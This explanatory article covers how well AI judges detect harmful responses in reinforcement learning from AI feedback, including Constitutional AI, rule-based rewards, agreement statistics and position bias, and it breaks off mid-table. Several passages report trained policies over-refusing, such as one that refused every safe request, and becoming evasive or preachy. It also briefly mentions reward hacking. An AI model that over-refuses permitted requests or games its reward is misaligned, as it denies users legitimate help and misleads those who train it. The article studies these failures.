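# How reliable AI models are as judges of harmful outputs in reinforcement learning from AI feedback

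## What the judge does in reinforcement learning from AI feedback

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model with rewards based on how a second language model, the judge, evaluates its responses. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, coined the name and replaced every human label for harm with a model's. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) now calls RLAIF a default method. When the judge's job is to spot harmful responses, its mistakes affect the reward, so the trained model's behavior depends on how often the judge is wrong and whether it tends to miss harmful responses or flag harmless ones.

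### Training with a reward

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. Developers then fine-tune it on example answers so that it follows instructions. Some qualities are hard to teach this way because no single example answer captures them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, lists harmlessness, tone and politeness among these qualities. It also notes that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

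Reinforcement learning exploits that. The model, which researchers call the policy at this stage, writes its own answers. Each answer gets a number, the reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method, the numbers go back to people: paid raters read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Raters can't keep up with everything a policy writes during training, so developers train a preference model on their choices, typically tens of thousands of them, and that model then scores any response it receives. The standard formula ties the scores r to the choices:

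P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A response that scores 2 points higher than another should win about 88% of comparisons between them. Only the difference in scores matters, so adding 10 to every score would not change the expected win rates.

RLAIF keeps this procedure but has an AI model pick the better response. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods at Google. They also tested direct-RLAIF, in which the judge scores each response during training and there is no preference model. Any error the judge makes then goes directly into the policy's reward, whereas with a preference model the error reaches the policy only if the preference model learns it from the labels.

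### Why developers replaced the raters

The most obvious reason to use a model as the judge is price. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs $1 or more in 2026, sometimes above $10, and that a model's label costs less than one cent. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) reports $1.30 for a human-labelled sample and between one and two cents for a synthetic one, which covers writing the conversation as well as judging it. On helpfulness, human labels never beat synthetic ones for the same money, although the gains from synthetic data levelled off within a few hundred dollars. The study didn't train on harm labels, so its training result may not apply to them, though the price gap surely does.

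Human safety labels also go out of date when the rules about harm change. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), working at OpenAI, describe this problem in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* and add that the labels are slow and costly to collect. Developers can also fail to convey their instructions fully to raters. In one of the paper's experiments, some raters who ranked responses to messages about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline, which is no use to someone in another country. Correcting such problems often requires people to relabel the data, whereas a developer using an AI judge can rewrite the instructions and run the labelling again.

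Labelling harmful text can also harm the people who do it. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reported for TIME on the outsourced workers who helped make ChatGPT less toxic. In TheWrap's *He Helped Train ChatGPT*, Mophat Okinyi, a quality analyst on one such team, said that repeated exposure to explicit text had caused insomnia, anxiety, depression and panic attacks. *Locating Risk* (2025) cites studies that found secondary trauma, burnout and post-traumatic stress among people who label, moderate or deliberately provoke harmful text. Some researchers now give this as a reason for using models. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), which concerns hate speech in TikTok comments, names reducing human exposure as an aim. But *Locating Risk* warns that as machines take over the routine labelling, people increasingly get the complex and sensitive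 material that remains.

Replacing human raters with an AI judge changes the kind of error in the training data. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias", while AI data is low-noise and high-bias. Human raters make different mistakes, many of which cancel out. A single AI judge tends to repeat the same mistake on similar responses, so the policy can learn it.

In a study by Lee and colleagues, human evaluators rated 88% of responses from the policy trained on AI labels as harmless, compared with 76% for the policy trained on human labels and 64% for the model before reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that using AI labels instead of human labels can still reduce harmful output. It is weaker evidence that the judge was accurate, since a policy that refused every request would also score very well on this measure.

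### One harmful request, from prompt to update

Bai and colleagues use the example of a user who asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. Suppose the policy writes two responses. One names an app and says it will log the user in. The other declines, explains that this would invade the neighbour's privacy, and mentions that it may be illegal. The judge receives the request, both responses and an instruction to choose the less harmful one, and returns a probability of, say, 0.9 for the refusal. The preference model trains on this judgement and many thousands like it, and learns to score such refusals above instructions for breaking in.

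During reinforcement learning, the policy responds to the request again, and the preference model scores the response. In the algorithm that Lee and colleagues used, the update depends on how far the score is above or below a baseline, which is an estimate of the policy's expected score on that prompt. For illustration, if the baseline is 0.1, declining might score 0.8 and giving the instructions −0.5. Declining is then 0.7 above the baseline, so the update makes every word of that response more likely. The instructions are 0.6 below it, so their words become less likely. Because the score covers the whole response, the policy gets no information about which sentence raised or lowered it.

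Developers usually penalize the policy for drifting too far from the starting model. Without this penalty, the policy can learn to produce odd text that scores highly but reads badly, which is one form of reward hacking. Neither the penalty nor any other part of the loop checks whether the judge's verdict was right. If the judge had assigned 0.9 to the break-in instructions, and the preference model had learned that preference, the same process would have trained the policy to give them.

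A verdict can take three forms:

- A comparison picks the less harmful of two responses, often with a probability attached.
- A score places one response on a scale, such as the 1 to 10 that Lee and colleagues used for direct-RLAIF.
- A safe/unsafe classification puts one response on one side of a line.

A pairwise comparison ranks one response above the other even when both are dangerous or both are harmless. Lee and colleagues found that many of the responses they showed human evaluators were equally safe, so they stopped asking for rankings and had the evaluators rate each response separately as harmless or harmful.

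### What counts as harm, and why refusing isn't always best

Bai and colleagues define harmfulness to include both responses that harm the user, such as encouraging someone to hurt themselves, and responses that help the user achieve harmful aims, such as the wifi instructions. Developers turn this definition into written policies that name specific areas. The example policy that Mu and colleagues use covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and they say that a real product would need to cover many more areas.

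A response can discuss harm without being harmful. For instance, Mu and colleagues include requests to classify a hateful passage, which the policy should carry out. The level of detail also matters. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's later test for illicit requests, which is whether a response would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. Under this test, a response may give a broad overview of how car thieves operate but not targeted, actionable guidance. A judge therefore has to assess what the response would let somebody do, and alarming words in the prompt are a poor guide to that.

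Bai and colleagues point out that an assistant that answered every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but completely useless. Their earlier assistant often refused controversial questions because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts. The right response depends on the request. Mu and colleagues distinguish between a brief, neutral refusal, a softer refusal that acknowledges the user's distress (for requests about self-harm), and plain compliance.

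Requests with both innocent and dangerous uses are harder to judge. Yuan and colleagues gave o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse, two prompts that asked for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material from a distance. It answered the neutrally worded prompt in full and flatly refused the one that sounded more suspicious. Its successor GPT-5, which was trained with a different reward, responded to the neutral prompt by withholding the operational details, pointing to safety standards and offering other help. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research that also aims to replace bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. This makes the judge's task harder, because it can no longer assume that a refusal is a good response.

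### The errors a judge can make

Researchers measure a judge's reliability by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, usually from people. When the verdict is either safe or unsafe, the comparison has four possible outcomes. The table shows invented counts of each for 1,000 responses, 50 of them harmful.

| | Reference label: harmful | Reference label: harmless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge's verdict: unsafe | Caught harm (30) | False alarm (40) |
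| Judge's verdict: safe | Missed harm (20) | Correct pass (910) |

This judge agrees with the reference labels 94% of the time, which sounds excellent. A judge that called everything safe would agree 95% of the time and catch nothing. That is why researchers report other measures:

- Precision is the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct: 30 / (30 + 40), or 43%.
- Recall is the share of harmful responses that the judge catches: 30 / (30 + 20), or 60%.
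- Cohen's kappa is agreement corrected for chance: κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement that two raters would reach by luck if each kept to their own overall rate of "unsafe" verdicts.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the table, the agreement expected by chance (p_e) is about 0.887, so kappa is only 0.47. The judge that calls everything safe has a kappa of exactly 0.

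Real data show the same effect. In a study by Banerjee and colleagues, two people compared the same 50 pairs of helpfulness responses and agreed on 80% of them, with a kappa of 0.58. Two model judges agreed more often, on 84% of a much larger set, but their agreement beyond chance was lower, with a kappa of 0.44. These figures imply that chance alone would produce about 52% agreement between the people and about 71% between the models.

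Kappa measures agreement between judges, not whether they are correct. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of what happens when training rewards misbehaviour, reports a kappa of 0.88 between judges from two model families that rated the harmfulness of answers to 300 requests. This high agreement makes it unlikely that the results depend on the quirks of one model. But two judges with the same blind spot would also agree, so their ratings still need to be compared with people's.

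The judge's two kinds of error, missed harms and false alarms, push the policy in opposite directions. Yuan and colleagues use a reward that multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. For example, the policy might be able to give a bare refusal (helpfulness 0.2), a careful general answer (0.7) or full dangerous instructions (0.9). A correct judge gives these safety scores of 1, 1 and 0, so the rewards are 0.2, 0.7 and 0, and the careful answer has the highest reward. If the judge misses the harm in the instructions, their reward rises to 0.9 and the policy learns to give them. If the judge instead wrongly gives the careful answer a safety score of 0, the bare refusal has the highest reward. With enough of these false alarms, the policy learns to over-refuse, declining requests that it should answer.

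These errors don't cancel out, because they fall on different requests. Training with a judge whose overall figures look balanced can still make a policy too willing on one topic and too cautious on another. Mu and colleagues worked with some reward models that were overcautious and others that sometimes preferred unsafe responses. The judge in the table passes 40% of the harmful responses and wrongly flags about 4% of the harmless ones. A developer would need both rates, not just a single agreement figure, to guess which way the policy will move.

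Judge refusal is a fifth outcome, which is not in the table. The judge declines to give a verdict, or a filter stops it from giving one. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, for example, the harm judge's provider blocked some of the responses that the judge was supposed to rate.

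## How a judge compares two responses

The comparison method dates from 15 December 2022, when Bai and colleagues released *Constitutional AI*. The "constitution" is a short list of principles that people wrote to tell the judge what to look for. People still supplied all the labels for helpfulness.

### From a prompt to a label

Labelling starts with a red-team prompt, a message designed to draw out a harmful response. Bai and colleagues used 42,496 written by people and another 140,335 generated by a language model. The policy writes two responses to each prompt. A model had earlier criticized and rewritten harmful answers, and the policy was fine-tuned on the rewrites, so many pairs probably contain nothing flagrantly harmful.

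A script then draws one of 16 principles at random and builds a multiple-choice question. The question contains the conversation, the principle and the two responses, marked (A) and (B), and ends with the words "The answer is:". A few solved examples in the same format come before it, because the judge is a pretrained model that has only learned to continue text. Under one principle, the judge should choose the less harmful response, the one that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.

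A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so the developers can read the log-probabilities of "(A)" and "(B)" without having the judge write an answer.

Take a prompt from the paper's appendix, in which a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. Say response A recommends going when the store is busy and taking small items, while response B advises against theft and mentions food banks. Suppose the log-probabilities are −3.0 for A and −0.9 for B. As ordinary probabilities, these are about 0.05 and 0.41. They don't add up to 1 because the model also gives some probability to other continuations, such as a line break. Normalizing removes those:

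P(B is less harmful) = 0.41 / (0.05 + 0.41) ≈ 0.89

The pair goes into the training data with a soft label of 0.89 for B and 0.11 for A. A hard label would record only that B scored higher.

### What the preference model learns from the label

The preference model's training loss measures how badly its scores fit the labels. Lee and colleagues spell out the loss for human labels, which is −log σ(d), where d is the winner's score minus the loser's. For soft labels they use the cross-entropy, which counts both possible outcomes in proportion to the label:

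L = −p · log σ(d) − (1 − p) · log(1 − σ(d))

Here p is the label for B, and d is now B's score minus A's. Suppose the preference model scores B at 0.8 and A at 0.5. The gap is 0.3, so the model predicts that B wins 57% of the time, and the loss is 0.59. Training widens the gap until d = log(p / (1 − p)), which is about 2.1 for this label. The loss is then 0.35, and widening the gap further would raise it. This 2.1 is also the difference between the judge's two log-probabilities, so a preference model that fitted this label perfectly would match the judge's confidence as well as its choice.

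| Label for B | Score gap with the lowest loss |
| --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 0.89 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 |
| 1 (hard label) | no limit |

Training on hard labels pushes the two responses' scores apart as much when the judge was 51% sure of its verdict as when it was 99% sure. Bai and colleagues report that soft labels gave much better results than hard ones, but they give no figures. They suspect that soft labels worked because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated.

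The preference model was trained on 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness, one per red-team prompt, and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then used another 491,142 red-team prompts that the judge had never labelled. For most of the harm-related rewards, the preference model was therefore extrapolating from the judge's verdicts.

### The 438-comparison test

To find out whether models could judge responses, Bai and colleagues tested them on 438 comparisons for which researchers had already chosen the better response. Of these, 221 came from earlier work at Anthropic. Models were already getting well over 90% of those right, so the team wrote 217 harder ones. Most of the new comparisons tested subtle harms, and some required the judge to prefer a helpful, harmless answer over an evasive one.

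The paper compared the judges with a preference model trained on several hundred thousand human labels. Judges came closer to its performance as they got larger, and the larger ones improved significantly when they reasoned step by step before answering. The paper predicts from this trend that judges with more than 52 billion parameters, the largest size it tested, would be competitive with preference models trained on human labels.

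This is decent evidence that the idea was worth trying, but the test is small and covers helpfulness and honesty as well as harm. At an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error on 438 questions is nearly 4 percentage points. A second test, on 254 whole conversations, asked models whether the assistant had behaved harmfully. It included only conversations that two people had both rated at an extreme of the harmfulness scale, so it leaves out borderline cases, where a judge is most likely to be wrong.

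The calibration check used the same kind of material as the 438-comparison test, with questions the researchers had written so that one answer was better. When a calibrated judge gives an answer a 0.8 probability of being better, it is right about 80% of the time, and the 52-billion-parameter judge came reasonably close to this. The policy's own pairs often have no clear winner, and nobody checked the judge's calibration on them.

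### Sixteen principles instead of one

Each comparison used only one of the 16 principles, but the preference model learned from all the comparisons together. Bai and colleagues found that this made its scores notably more robust than using a single principle throughout. This is probably because any one wording has quirks, and a model trained on 16 wordings can't fit the quirks of every one.

The principles vary in content, and according to the paper they were chosen in a fairly ad hoc way. Several list particular harms, such as racism or encouraging crime. One refers to Martin Luther King Jr. and Mahatma Gandhi. Two concern only manner, such as which response is the most "thoughtful, respectful and cordial". Because the script drew principles at random, about one in eight "harmlessness" labels recorded which response was more courteous.

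According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), a philosophical paper about what annotators' judgements are for, the designers choose the principles, but the judge's verdict on whether a principle applies rests on how people used words like "harmful" in its pretraining data. The developer can change the question the judge is given by editing the constitution, but has much less control over how the judge interprets the words.

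### Step-by-step reasoning and clamped labels

Bai and colleagues also tried a judge that wrote out its reasoning before choosing. They used a helpful-only model, which wrote better reasoning than a pretrained one. This raised accuracy on the test questions, but the reasoning usually ended by naming the better response, so the probability used as the soft label was nearly always close to 0 or 1. Policies trained on these labels gave more extreme responses.

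The remedy was to clamp the probabilities, moving any value outside a set range to the nearest end of that range. Bai and colleagues found that a range of 20–80% helped slightly and 40–60% helped more, so they used 40–60% for their main results. A probability of 99% became 60%, so the preference model would learn a score gap of 0.41 instead of 4.6.

Clamping makes every verdict equally weak, but it doesn't recover the judge's uncertainty. If nearly every verdict is close to 0 or 1, nearly every clamped label is 0.4 or 0.6, and the preference model can't tell an obvious case from a close one. With smaller score gaps, the policy probably gains less reward to offset the penalty for drifting from its starting point. That would explain the milder responses, although the paper doesn't test this.

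Developers can also sample the judge's reasoning several times and average the resulting probabilities. Bai and colleagues got a further small gain on their test by averaging five samples. But when Lee and colleagues later averaged 16 samples on a different task, judging summaries, agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how random the sampling was.

### What the labels did to the policy

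Crowdworkers compared the trained policies in conversations they wrote themselves. They judged the policies trained with AI feedback significantly more harmless than those trained with human harm labels. Policies trained with a judge that reasoned before comparing responses seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the others. Bai and colleagues say the policies trained with AI feedback were virtually never evasive.

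The comparison was not quite fair to the human labels. The crowdworkers who supplied them had been asked simply to choose the more harmless response, which tended to favour evasive ones. The crowdworkers who tested the finished policies were told to prefer a thoughtful response over an evasive one when both were equally harmless. So the policies trained on human labels were tested against a different standard from the one they had learned, while the AI judge used principles written for the new aims. Some of the advantage may therefore come from better instructions rather than a better judge. The comparison does show how easily a developer can change an AI judge's standard, since changing the standard for the human labels would have meant collecting them again.

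Too much training against these labels made some policies overly harsh with users who sent harmful prompts. Others added stock reassurances, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of their responses. One policy correctly rejected a question about white superiority and then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." The preference model had presumably learned to associate warm language and firm condemnation with harmless responses, so training pushed the policy to produce more of both. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage preachy or accusatory responses, and this seemed to help.

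### Showing each pair in both orders

A judge comparing two responses may favour one because it appears first or second. Bai and colleagues describe no correction for this position bias. Lee and colleagues (2023) measured it and adopted a simple fix.

In one study, judges of three sizes, all from Google's PaLM 2 family, compared pairs of summaries, then compared them again with the order reversed. The largest judge contradicted itself by picking the same position both times on 18% of pairs. The middle one did so on 21% and the smallest on 56%. When the largest judge contradicted itself, it nearly always favoured the summary shown first, while the two smaller judges nearly always favoured the second. The study doesn't report the same measurement for harm.

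Running the judge with the responses in both orders and averaging the probabilities can correct for position bias. Suppose a judge gives response A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.35 when it comes second. The two verdicts conflict, but the average is 0.625, a mild preference for A. If the bias adds about as much in one order as it subtracts in the other, most of it cancels and the underlying preference remains. This method requires twice as many runs of the judge.

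### How Lee and colleagues compared AI and human labels

For harmlessness, Lee and colleagues used comparisons that Anthropic had published with human labels, and had the largest PaLM 2 model label the same pairs. They trained a preference model on each set of labels, then used each preference model to train a policy that started from the smallest PaLM 2 model. Unlike Bai and colleagues, they asked the judge to pick the more harmful response. Their prompt included two solved examples, one about embezzling money and one about ransomware.

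One study tested ten versions of a harmlessness prompt on a sample of response pairs, with and without detailed instructions, examples and step-by-step reasoning. Agreement with human labels ranged from 69.2% to 72.1%, where guessing would give 50%. The best version was short, with two examples and no reasoning. Reasoning helped a little when the prompt was short and had no examples, but it lowered agreement when the prompt had detailed instructions and examples. Most of these differences could be due to chance, because with 3,000 to 4,000 comparisons each figure has a margin of error of about 1.5 points.

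When people rated the finished policies, the one trained on AI labels scored 88%, the one trained on human labels 76%, and the starting model 64%. The advantage of AI labels over human labels is statistically significant. Because longer responses can sway raters, the study also estimated the rates at equal length. The advantage remained, with 91% for AI labels, 78% for human labels and 64% for the starting model.

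### Why a judge that often disagrees with people can still help

A policy trained with a judge that disagreed with more than a quarter of the human labels was more harmless than a policy trained on the human labels themselves. There are good reasons to doubt that the human labels are all correct, so the judge was not necessarily wrong when it disagreed with them.

Lee and colleagues tested both preference models on human harmlessness labels that neither had seen. The model trained on human labels agreed with 72.1% of them, and the one trained on AI labels agreed with 69.7%. People also often disagree with each other. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), which collected separate human labels for safety and helpfulness, crowdworkers agreed with each other on 66.53% of safety comparisons. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT,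 people labelling general preferences agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The datasets differ, but these figures suggest that 70% agreement is close to what a second person would achieve.

Some of the human labels are probably wrong. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audited the test portion of Anthropic's data, which covers helpfulness as well as harmlessness, using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which flagged errors in 18.4% of randomly chosen pairs. The exact figure is uncertain, because when two other models re-examined the pairs, any two of the three agreed on only 60–68% of them.

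A judge's rate of agreement with human labels isn't enough to determine its accuracy, because some of the labels are wrong. If 18.4% of them are wrong and the judge's mistakes are independent of the human ones, a judge that agrees with 72.1% of the labels is correct about 85% of the time. But its accuracy could be as low as 54% if the same features fool people and the judge, or as high as 91% if the judge is right wherever people are wrong.

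The kind of errors a judge makes matters at least as much as the number. If a judge picks the wrong response 28% of the time, at random and regardless of topic, the average label for the better response is 0.72. The preference model then still learns to favor the better response, by a score gap of about 0.9, though less strongly than it would from error-free labels. If a judge is instead always wrong on certain topics that make up 28% of pairs, and always right on the rest, its overall agreement is the same, but the preference model learns to reward the more harmful response on those topics. Errors on pairs of equally safe responses would do little damage. Lee and colleagues didn't sort the judge's disagreements by topic or severity, so we can't tell from their result which kind of judge they had.

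Young (2026), in *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?*, offers a more general explanation. In this theory, a response corresponds to a point in a space of features, and true safety increases in one direction through that space. The judge's preferences also have a direction, and training shifts the policy that way. For a small amount of training, the change in average safety is approximately

λ · ⟨Σv_c, v*⟩

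where λ is the size of the shift, v_c is the judge's direction, v* is the direction of true safety, and Σ describes how the policy's responses vary. Safety improves whenever this number is positive. If the responses vary equally in all directions, the judge only has to point less than 90 degrees away from true safety. A judge whose direction has a correlation of 0.3 with true safety would still improve the policy, at about a third of the rate of one with a correlation of 0.95.

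The theory also offers an explanation for why a model that can recognize harm in its own responses still produces harmful ones. Young argues that ordinary text prediction makes little use of what the model has learned about harm, while a question about harm makes the model use that knowledge. This is still conjecture. The paper reports no new experiments and assumes that safety is a roughly linear property of the model's internal features. Its condition also holds only for small shifts, so it gives no assurance about long training, which is when Bai and colleagues' policies became harsh. A badly chosen principle could also lead the judge to prefer the wrong response. Young suggests that telling a judge to avoid preachiness might do this, and Bai and colleagues' constitution includes such an instruction.

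A simpler explanation may be that the policy benefited mainly from a stronger model's knowledge, since Lee and colleagues' harm judge was much larger than the policy. The survey *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) reports this criticism of RLAIF in general. The best evidence against it comes from summarization, where a policy trained with a judge of its own size beat the starting model in 68% of comparisons, compared with 71% for a policy trained with the large judge. The difference was not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues didn't run that experiment for harmlessness.

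The harmlessness experiment shows that one judge with about 72% agreement produced labels good enough to beat one set of human labels, on one measure. Imperfect human labels, random errors and a stronger judge could each explain that result, and the study can't separate them. It also doesn't show how accurate a judge has to be. The one experiment that varied the quality of the labels again used summaries. When the judge's agreement rose from 76.1% to 78.0%, people preferred the resulting policy 59% of the time. Oddly, the preference model used to train the better policy was less accurate on held-out human labels than the other model, at 74.2% against 77.9%. Lee and colleagues concluded that the real test of a preference model is to train a policy with it and have people evaluate the result.

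### What later work changed

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared taking a judge's single most likely answer with averaging over all its possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. On two standard sets of human-labelled comparisons, the average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases.

They also found that it matters when the results from the two orders are combined. When a small judge, Llama 3.1 8B, chose a verdict in each order before the two were combined, its accuracy was 56.7%. Averaging the probabilities before choosing a verdict, as Lee and colleagues did, raised accuracy to 73.1% on the same comparisons. Conflicting verdicts cancel into a tie, as they would in the 0.9 and 0.35 example, but the average of the probabilities still reflects which preference was stronger.

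Wang and colleagues confirmed that reasoning makes a judge's probabilities more extreme. When GPT-4o compared pairs, the spread of its probabilities was about 30 times smaller with reasoning than without it. On the safety questions, reasoning lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 90.8% to 88.5% but raised that of Llama 3.1 8B from 72.7% to 78.1%. A weaker judge seems to gain more from reasoning than it loses from having less fine-grained probabilities. The study didn't train a policy on the judges' labels.

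Those judges were ordinary models told to explain themselves first. Newer models have a built-in thinking mode, and *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that switching it on made the small model Qwen 3 4B more resistant to every bias in the test, including position bias. On one difficult set of questions, its verdicts were 5 to 12 points more consistent, depending on the bias. Reasoning may therefore make a judge's choices more consistent while making its stated confidence less useful.

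Developers now also train judges to compare responses. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the dominant method, in which the judge reasons, gives a verdict and receives a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the reference label and 0 if it doesn't. This improves the judge's choices but doesn't reward it for expressing uncertainty. If the judge gives A a 60% chance of being right, choosing A every time produces the highest average reward. If training succeeds, the judge's probabilities will move towards 0 and 1, and a developer who wants soft labels will face the problem that Bai and colleagues solved by clamping.

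Another change, direct preference optimization (DPO), removes the separate preference model. It uses the same kind of loss but replaces the score with β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), which measures how much more likely the policy has become to give response y than a reference model is. The comparisons then train the policy directly. *Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) used DPO to repeat the Constitutional AI procedure on Llama 3 8B, with GPT-4o as the judge and about 5,000 training comparisons. The share of harmful prompts that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%, but scores on a general conversation test also fell by 9.8%.

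Zhang's final model also tended to repeat the same polite sentence at the end of its responses. Zhang traced this to repeated emojis in the rewritten answers from the first round of fine-tuning, before the judge had labelled anything, although it resembles the stock phrases in Bai and colleagues' overtrained policies. The safety gain is also hard to attribute to the judge, because the experiment compares the final model only with one trained on neither the rewritten answers nor the judge's labels.

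Later variants also changed where the principles come from. Collective Constitutional AI takes them from members of the public. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* explains that Inverse Constitutional AI has a language model extract them from existing human labels. This makes the standard behind those labels easier to inspect, but the extracted principles also carry over any mistakes the raters made, including any preference for evasive answers.

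## How a judge scores one response against written rules

A judge that picks the less harmful of two responses must decide for itself what counts as harm. Mu and colleagues object to this feature of *Constitutional AI* and similar methods because a company that runs a chatbot needs to control which requests the chatbot refuses, and even how it words a refusal. A principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" doesn't specify either.

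Developers now write the rules out in detail, and they often have the judge score each response on its own during training instead of labelling pairs of responses for a preference model.

### Reading the reward straight from the judge

A preference model usually learns from responses that the policy wrote before reinforcement learning began. As training changes the policy, its responses look less like those examples, and the preference model's scores become less trustworthy. Lee and colleagues call this staleness. Developers can periodically label new responses and retrain the preference model, but that takes time. Direct-RLAIF avoids the problem because the judge scores each new response as the policy writes it and was never trained on the old responses.

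The prompt asks the judge for a score from 1 to 10. For helpfulness, 1 means a useless and dishonest response and 10 a perfectly helpful and honest one. The developers read and normalize the probabilities of the ten scores, as they do for the two answers in a comparison, and take the weighted average:

s = 1 · P(1) + 2 · P(2) + … + 10 · P(10)

Suppose the judge gives a probability of 0.2 to a score of 7, 0.5 to 8 and 0.3 to 9. Then s = 1.4 + 4.0 + 2.7 = 8.1. Lee and colleagues rescale the result to run from −1 to 1. The simplest formula for this is 2(s − 1)/9 − 1, which gives a reward of about 0.58.

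The average preserves some of the judge's uncertainty, but not how its probability is spread across the scores. A judge split evenly between 5 and 6 and a judge split evenly between 1 and 10 both produce an average of 5.5 and a reward of 0. If the scale measured harm, the second judge would be split between "perfectly safe" and "extremely harmful", but the policy would receive the same reward as for a middling response.

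Lee and colleagues used the smallest PaLM 2 model as the judge to save computing. People preferred the resulting direct-RLAIF policy's summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time. When the same judge instead labelled pairs to train a preference model, people preferred the resulting policy's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time. When people compared the two trained policies, they preferred the direct-RLAIF one 60% of the time, or 56% after correcting for length. On helpful dialogue, the direct-RLAIF policy beat the starting model in 66% of comparisons, even though the starting model itself was the judge during training.

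Lee and colleagues suggest that the gain comes from skipping the preference model, which can become outdated during training. The gain may also come from avoiding position bias, which was severe when the smallest PaLM 2 model compared pairs. Scoring one response at a time removes this bias because there is no order.

Direct-RLAIF requires running the judge on every response during training. A developer who labels a fixed set of pairs instead runs the judge only once on each, which makes a bigger judge more practical. The largest PaLM 2 model agreed with human labels on 78.0% of summary comparisons, compared with only 62.7% for the smallest. Lee and colleagues didn't try direct-RLAIF on harmlessness, so these results are only indirect evidence about judging harm.

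### What a preference model can fail to learn

Mu and colleagues had a more concrete reason to keep safety rules out of a preference model. They first trained a policy on human safety ratings. Experienced raters collected four responses to each prompt and scored them from 1 to 7 under detailed guidelines. The policy refused every safe request in the evaluation, and so earned a "perfect" score on safety.

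The problem came from the mix of responses, not the ratings. The instructions asked raters for diverse responses but didn't specify how often the set for a safe request should include a refusal, and only a third of the sets did. The preference model's training data therefore contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones, and the model scored refusing a safe request almost as highly as answering it. Safety ratings made up only 1% of that data, but the imbalance was enough to ruin the policy. The team inserted refusals from a list of about 50 into the data and trained again.

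A judge that checks each response against the rule "answer safe requests" would penalize even the first refusal of a safe request. This is the main argument for putting the rules directly into the reward.

### From a policy to yes/no questions

Mu and colleagues' method, Rule Based Rewards, starts with two documents. The content policy sorts requests into categories within each area of harm, and the behaviour policy says whether the model should respond to each category with a hard refusal, a soft refusal or compliance. In the self-harm area, for example, the model should comply with a request for a story whose main character dies by suicide, but give a soft refusal to someone who asks for methods.

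The team then breaks the desired behaviour into 21 propositions, which are true-or-false statements about the response. Examples include that the response contains a short apology, criticizes the user's values, contains disallowed content, or refers to itself in the third person. For each proposition, the judge (a helpful-only model) receives the relevant policy text and some solved examples, and answers yes or no. The reward uses the probabilities the judge assigns to the two answers rather than the bare yes or no.

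This design is based on the observation that models answer one narrow question more accurately than they rate a response against a long policy. The design also makes the judge's reasoning easy to check, because a developer can see which answer was wrong.

The same proposition can count for or against a response. For example, encouraging the user to seek professional help is required in a soft refusal but is a fault in a hard one. The rules therefore combine propositions to define five classes of response: ideal, acceptable with minor faults of style, unacceptable, illogical, and disallowed. To get the probability of a class, the developers multiply the probabilities of the propositions that define it, then scale the five results so they add up to 1.

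In these experiments, automatic labels determined which rules applied to each request. People agreed with 85% of the labels for requests to answer, 90% of those for hard refusals and 96% of those for soft refusals. When a label is wrong, the judge can answer every question correctly and still reward the wrong behaviour.

### Turning the answers into a reward

The total reward adds the rules to the score from an ordinary preference model, which learned only about helpfulness:

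R_total = R_helpfulness + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Each φ is a feature, the probability of one proposition or one class, and each w is that feature's weight. Hard refusals are scored on 20 features, soft refusals on 23 and compliance on 18.

The example below uses a request for malware and only the five class features. Mu and colleagues tried these hand-picked weights: 1 for ideal, 1/3 for acceptable, −1/3 for unacceptable or illogical, and −1 for disallowed. The example's probabilities and helpfulness scores are invented.

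- "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The judge's answers give 0.95 for ideal, 0.03 for acceptable and 0.02 for unacceptable. The rule score is 0.95 + 0.01 − 0.007 ≈ 0.95.
- "That request is reprehensible, and I won't help you." The answers give 0.04 for ideal, 0.06 for acceptable and 0.90 for unacceptable. The rule score is 0.04 + 0.02 − 0.30 = −0.24.
- Working malware. The answers give 0.97 for disallowed and 0.03 for unacceptable, and the rule score is −0.98.

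| Response | Helpfulness | Rule score | Total | Total with rule weights tripled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good refusal | 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 2.96 |
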